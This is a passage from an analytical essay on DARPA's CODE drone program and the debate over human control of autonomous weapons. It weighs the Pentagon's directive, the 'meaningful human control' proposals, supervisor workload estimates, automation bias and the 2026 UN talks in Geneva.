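Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, criticized CODE in the journal *Nature* in 2015. He wrote that CODE and Fast Lightweight Autonomy, a DARPA project on small drones that fly unaided through buildings, "foreshadow planned uses" of lethal autonomous weapons. He argued that DARPA wanted CODE aircraft to carry out a whole strike where jamming made contact with a human commander impossible, which would leave the decisions to the aircraft.

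That last step does not always follow. A commander may have chosen the targets before takeoff, the aircraft may hold fire, or the link may partly survive. DARPA does not appear to have answered Russell directly, but Tousley made the last of these points when Scharre raised the problem of jamming. He expected jamming, though not "everywhere, all the time," and said a 1,000-mile link was much easier to jam than one between two missiles 300 meters apart. But the short link only connects the missiles to each other, so it helps a human supervisor only if it is part of a chain of such links that reaches the supervisor.

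The 2012 directive is a better answer to Russell because its lost-communications rule prohibited a semi-autonomous CODE team from choosing new targets under jamming, which is what worried him. But the Pentagon could still have approved an autonomous version through senior review. Scharre rejected Russell's criticism of Fast Lightweight Autonomy because the project did no work on finding or attacking targets. He was closer to Russell on CODE, concluding that the program seemed to allow for drones with authority to attack unexpected threats by themselves.

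The 2018 tests at Yuma support Russell's account of what the software could do. With communications denied, the aircraft engaged pop-up targets as well as planned ones, though only in simulation. DARPA said the vehicles "retained mission plan intent." Intent is a looser standard than the directive's, which depends on whether an operator selected the target. For example, a plan to clear a path through air defenses could cover a battery that nobody knew about, and that no operator had therefore selected.

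Even if the commander had authorized attacks on any missile battery that might appear, which is the explanation most favorable to DARPA, the authorization would have covered a class of targets rather than a specific group. A weapon that did the same thing in combat would be autonomous under the 2023 definition.

Russell had less evidence that the Pentagon planned to use such weapons. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed senior review. In 2026 Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon has not directly denied doing so. Russell's greatest fear, millions of tiny drones that hunt people, was also quite different from CODE. The known CODE scenarios involved missile systems, guns and other military equipment.

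### Why a research program avoids the review

Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive "does not, does not, cover S&T," or science and technology, the stage of laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments. The first senior review comes later, before "formal development." Formal development begins at a decision point called Milestone B for major weapons programs, and after a preliminary design review at the end of the technology maturation stage for others. The 2012 version also put the first review before formal development but did not define the term.

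The directive's text seems broader than Horowitz's summary. Both versions apply to the "design, development, acquisition, testing, fielding, and employment" of these weapons and cover the defense agencies, including DARPA. Horowitz may have meant that research programs do not need the senior review, or that they are not yet designing a particular weapon. The Tigersharks in CODE's flight tests were unarmed, which is another reason for those tests to fall outside the policy.

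DARPA could therefore test attacks on pop-up targets without anyone having to decide which class of weapon the software would create. That decision falls to whoever puts the software on an armed drone. Since 2023 the directive has explicitly required review when a non-autonomous weapon is modified to make it autonomous, unless an exemption applies. This matters for CODE because DARPA meant it to be an affordable addition to existing aircraft. The 2023 version also requires acquisition rules that make programs document why a weapon is exempt. Before that, according to Scharre, the process did not require anyone to consider whether a weapon needed the review, so a program that adopted CODE soon after DARPA finished it in 2019 could have skipped that step.

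There is a good case for exempting research from review. An experiment with simulated weapons endangers few people, and it may show that the autonomy does not work. Reviewers also need a reasonably definite design to judge. Scharre describes formal development as the point when a program starts spending large sums.

By that point, though, engineers may already have made the choices that matter most for human judgment. By the end of CODE, DARPA had software that could continue a mission and engage simulated targets without human contact. Reviewers could still demand changes, but they would be judging a capability that commanders had already seen work. DARPA could easily have reduced this problem by publishing the rules that governed an engagement at Yuma after the link went down.

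## Whether supervising a drone team is meaningful human control

The directive's standard is appropriate human judgment. Many states and campaigners want a different one, "meaningful human control" over every attack. The phrase comes from Article 36, a British organization that scrutinizes new weapons. Its managing partner, Richard Moyes, explained the idea in a background paper for UN talks in April 2016.

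Article 36 (2016) starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, has no substantive control. The second premise raises doubts about CODE, whose supervisor could approve a strike by clicking "Yes."

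Moyes lists four things that contribute to control: technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent; accurate information about the objective, the weapon and its surroundings; timely human judgment, with some chance to intervene; and accountability. He sets no minimum standard for any of them. Human Rights Watch (2016) ties "meaningful human control" to two functions of a weapon, selecting targets and engaging them. Critics find "meaningful" as vague as the directive's "appropriate," and Moyes largely concedes this. He offered the phrase as a way to organize the debate and wanted states to work out the details.

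### Where CODE falls on Sharkey's scale

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, is more definite. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted a scale from research on how people supervise machines:

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
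| 2 | The program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person has time to deliberate |
| 3 | The program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | The program selects a target and a person has a short time to veto it | Unacceptable |
| 5 | The program selects a target and attacks without a person | Unacceptable |

Sharkey does not discuss CODE, but CODE's approve-or-reject step fits level 3, since the software proposed both the target and the strike. The CODE video in which a team attacks a pop-up target without requesting approval belongs at level 4 if the commander could have stopped the attack, and at level 5 if not.

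The verdict on level 3 seems too sweeping. CODE's supervisor also chose the search area and type of target beforehand, and could send the aircraft back for more data instead of answering yes or no. Sharkey's own conditions for meaningful control include awareness of the target area, active thought about the attack, enough time to deliberate and a quick way to call the attack off. A supervisor who approves attacks with a button might meet these conditions with five minutes and good pictures, but not with eight seconds. The scale puts both cases at level 3.

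### The American objection to "control"

The United States rejected the emphasis on control in a working paper for the same UN talks, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018). It argued that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise "little, if any, judgment" if the operator "is only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the strikes the weapon recommends.

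The US delegation and Moyes, in his second premise, describe nearly the same person: an operator who presses a button by reflex. Moyes would say that this operator lacks meaningful control, and the US delegation would say that the operator lacks judgment, but neither would be satisfied with a CODE supervisor who approved everything. They disagree about what should replace reflexive approval. The United States argued that automation can improve judgment by taking over basic tasks, which leaves the operator more time to understand the wider situation.

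### The case against CODE's model

Critics of one-person drone teams can combine these points into an argument with three steps:

1. A person controls an attack only by making an informed decision about that attack.
2. One person in charge of many drones sees data that software has filtered, and has little time to judge it.
3. Approval therefore becomes a formality, and in practice the software decides.

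### Does every attack need its own decision?

Article 36 bases the first step on the law of war, which requires people who plan or decide on an attack to verify the target, weigh the expected harm to civilians and call the attack off if the facts change. Because these duties fall on humans, a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a person making a new legal judgment.

But Moyes also accepts that one attack can include several strikes on several objects. Even on the campaigners' terms, a supervisor who approves an attack on a known battery of four launchers has arguably made one decision about one attack, so the first step of the argument does not require separate approval for each missile.

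The US delegation argued that people can control force by setting in advance when, where and how a weapon may use it. It said a weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex would be comparable to artillery fired at the same ground. A weapon could also search for a signal that only military objects give off, such as enemy radar emissions.

Moyes has a good reply, which is that a commander can predict less as the area grows and the weapon operates for longer, since people and vehicles come and go. Autonomy could also lead militaries to call ever larger operations a single "attack," until one legal judgment covers a whole day's fighting. The American paper concedes part of this, acknowledging that even a strike on an authorized target can count as unintended if the facts have changed since the authorization, for example because the two sides have agreed to a cease-fire.

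Setting limits in advance is therefore a reasonable form of control for perhaps half an hour when the target is a battery that someone has already located. It is much weaker when the target is an area whose contents nobody knows, and weaker still once the link fails.

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, tries to reconcile the two standards. He urges the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control, but defines it loosely as a person's ability to understand a system and shape its outcomes. Designers, testers, operators and overseers can all contribute to this control, and less of it at one stage requires more at another. DiNapoli thinks the Pentagon already does most of this, and that American diplomats rejected "control" partly because they took it to mean manual control.

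DiNapoli gives an example close to CODE, in which a person overseeing a drone swarm cannot follow each drone but gets immediate feedback and corrects the swarm when some drones depart from the plan. DiNapoli compares this to making popcorn in a microwave, where the cook cannot control each kernel but can stop the oven if the popcorn starts to burn. But some popcorn has already burned by the time the cook notices, and the overseer may likewise notice an error after a drone has hit the wrong vehicle.

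DiNapoli also drops the requirement that a human be able to intervene, arguing that it doesn't match what states already do. Three of the four earlier definitions in the article include this requirement. Dropping it may be right for a weapon that shoots down artillery shells, but for drones that hunt vehicles on the ground, it removes the main safeguard against acting on an outdated approval.

### How many decisions fit into five minutes

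The second step of the argument depends partly on the share of a supervisor's time that decisions take up. That share equals the number of drones times the seconds each decision needs, divided by the seconds between one drone's decisions. The numbers below are invented, and DARPA does not appear to have published real ones for CODE.

If each drone needs a 40-second decision every 300 seconds, six drones would take 240 of those seconds, or 80 percent of the supervisor's time. Seven would take 93 percent, and twelve would take 160 percent, which is more time than one supervisor has.

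With twelve drones, the supervisor could either cut each decision to 25 seconds and spend the whole mission making decisions, or keep taking 40 seconds and fall behind. At 40 seconds each, the supervisor would get through seven and a half of the twelve requests arriving every five minutes, so 18 would be waiting after 20 minutes. Clearing them would take another 12 minutes even if no new ones came in, and by then many of the pictures would be too old to trust.

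Even 80 percent is worse than it sounds, because targets don't appear at regular intervals. If three of the six drones find something at the same moment, the supervisor makes the third decision two minutes later. That delay may be fine for a parked launcher but not for one about to drive off.

The critics can be answered with the same formula. If a better display halves the decision time to 20 seconds, twelve drones again take up 80 percent of the supervisor's time. If each drone needs a strike decision only every half hour, and flies, searches and relays messages on its own otherwise, twelve drones take up about 27 percent even at 40 seconds per decision. Approving a battery as a group would save more time. The limit on one supervisor therefore depends at least as much on how often the drones need a decision about force as on how many drones there are.

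With the faster display, twenty seconds may be enough because the software has put the right picture, the map and the nearby buildings on one screen, or because the supervisor has stopped checking. The formula gives the same result in either case.

### What DARPA measured with larger swarms

DARPA collected workload data in a later program, OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), which sent large groups of small ground and air robots into mock towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Their data come from the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The commander wore a virtual reality headset and directed the robots on a three-dimensional model of the town, mostly by launching prepared plans and assigning tasks to groups. Julie Adams compared this to a quarterback choosing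 a play, according to Oregon State University.

Two commanders took turns over 12 recorded shifts, four of which used only virtual robots. Sensors recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise, and an algorithm turned these into a workload score every five seconds. The score was in the overload range in 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or about 3 percent. During the busiest 35 minutes, when the team was showing visitors as many robots as it could launch, 16.2 percent of estimates were in that range. The commander deployed 103 different robots, real and virtual, over the rest of that shift.

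The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. It happened while the radio network kept failing and just after the team had restarted the system with 30 virtual robots, and the size of the swarm doesn't seem to have caused it. One commander also reported feeling "red lined" when choosing which robots to launch by hand, because the software could not be trusted to do it and a mistake could have sent real drones up near the safety crew. Automation reduced the workload while it worked, but breakdowns gave the commander extra work at the worst moment, and jamming could easily cause the same problem in combat.

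These results are good evidence that one trained person can keep a large robot team busy, but much weaker evidence about ordinary crews, because both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project since 2017. Other team members changed batteries and watched for danger, and one told the commander which plans to launch. The largest deployment, with 140 real robots at the launch site, had two commanders. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload with a model, although they expected vision to be a main source of strain.

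The larger gap on human control is that the study measured the commanders' workload but not how well they judged targets. Printed markers, similar to QR codes, stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs. A robot read each marker and looked up what it meant, so nobody had to decide whether a blurry shape was a missile launcher or a bus. The study also assumed a fast and reliable link to the commander, which CODE's designers expected to lose.

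Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, is more pessimistic after reviewing the technical literature. Each added robot makes a swarm harder to follow, and operators often misjudge what the swarm is doing. Supervising a swarm rather than steering it reduces fatigue but makes operators bored and inattentive, so they need time to work out what is happening when something goes wrong. An order that arrives late can also have the opposite of its intended effect.

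Verbruggen is most concerned about swarms that have no central planner, where group behavior emerges from simple robots reacting to their neighbors and even the designers struggle to predict it. A CODE team was smaller and presented its supervisor with a plan, so some of these concerns apply less to it. But boredom and delay could also affect a supervisor of six aircraft, especially one who waits an hour for a target and then gets three at once.

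### When approval becomes a habit

The third step of the argument, that approval turns into a formality, does not depend on overload. A supervisor with plenty of time may still accept whatever the software proposes without enough checking, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

Sharkey's main evidence is an experiment by Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automated systems. She tested an interface for redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it were significantly less accurate.

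A supervisor can prevent a wrong strike only when the software has made a mistake, so those cases matter far more than average accuracy. If the 90 percent confidence shown in CODE's demonstration video was reliable, about one in ten objects labeled with that confidence would be something else. A supervisor who approved 100 such proposals would let through about ten wrong strikes, as many as with no supervisor. One who caught eight of those ten would let through about two, but both arrangements would count as having a human in the loop.

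Air defense crews have faced this problem for decades. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogs 28 air defense systems and examines failures in which four systems shot down civilian airliners or friendly military aircraft. It found that automation had moved crews from active control to passive supervision and left them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles." Crews had little to do until they had to second-guess a fast and complicated machine.

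The friendly-fire cases include the US Army's Patriot system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. Sharkey blames the very short time operators had to veto an attack, but the American working paper concluded from studies of the Patriot accidents that operator error often causes such failures and that better training and procedures could prevent them. Bode and Watts agree that training is necessary but say it is not a complete solution. They want operators to understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to fail, to know the situation around the target, and to be able to question the machine's choice.

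Their argument is stronger, since a trained operator still needs time and independent information to notice an error. Their cases are limited evidence about CODE, though. They chose the shootdowns because something had gone wrong, so the cases cannot show how often supervision fails. Air defense crews may also have only seconds before a missile hits them, while a drone team that has found a parked launcher can often circle and take another picture.

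That difference means designers can improve the system. The software could show the supervisor an image without its suggested label and reveal the label only after the supervisor has identified the object. It could list the reasons for doubt next to the confidence figure, or block approval until the supervisor has opened the picture. These steps take time, so a supervisor who checks carefully can handle fewer drones.

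Testers could also measure how often supervisors approve targets out of habit. They could slip false targets into simulated missions and count how many the supervisor rejects, first with two drones, then with six, then with twelve. If rejections fall sharply between six and twelve, twelve is too many. DARPA does not appear to have published such a test for CODE. Without one, there is no good reason to assume either that CODE's supervisor would have caught the software's mistakes or that the approval would have been a formality.

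### The UN talks in November 2026

States could settle some of this by agreeing on a definition, but have not. In November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as land mines and blinding lasers, met in Geneva. They could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

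More than 100 states had pushed for new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. But the convention works by consensus, so one state can block the rest. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the failure of the talks to Russia. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) names the United States as well.

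The parties agreed to keep talking until 2028 and left open whether the result will be legally binding. An American drone team will still have to comply with the law of war and the Pentagon's directive, but unless states negotiate a treaty somewhere else, no international rule will specify how much its supervisor must see, know or decide.
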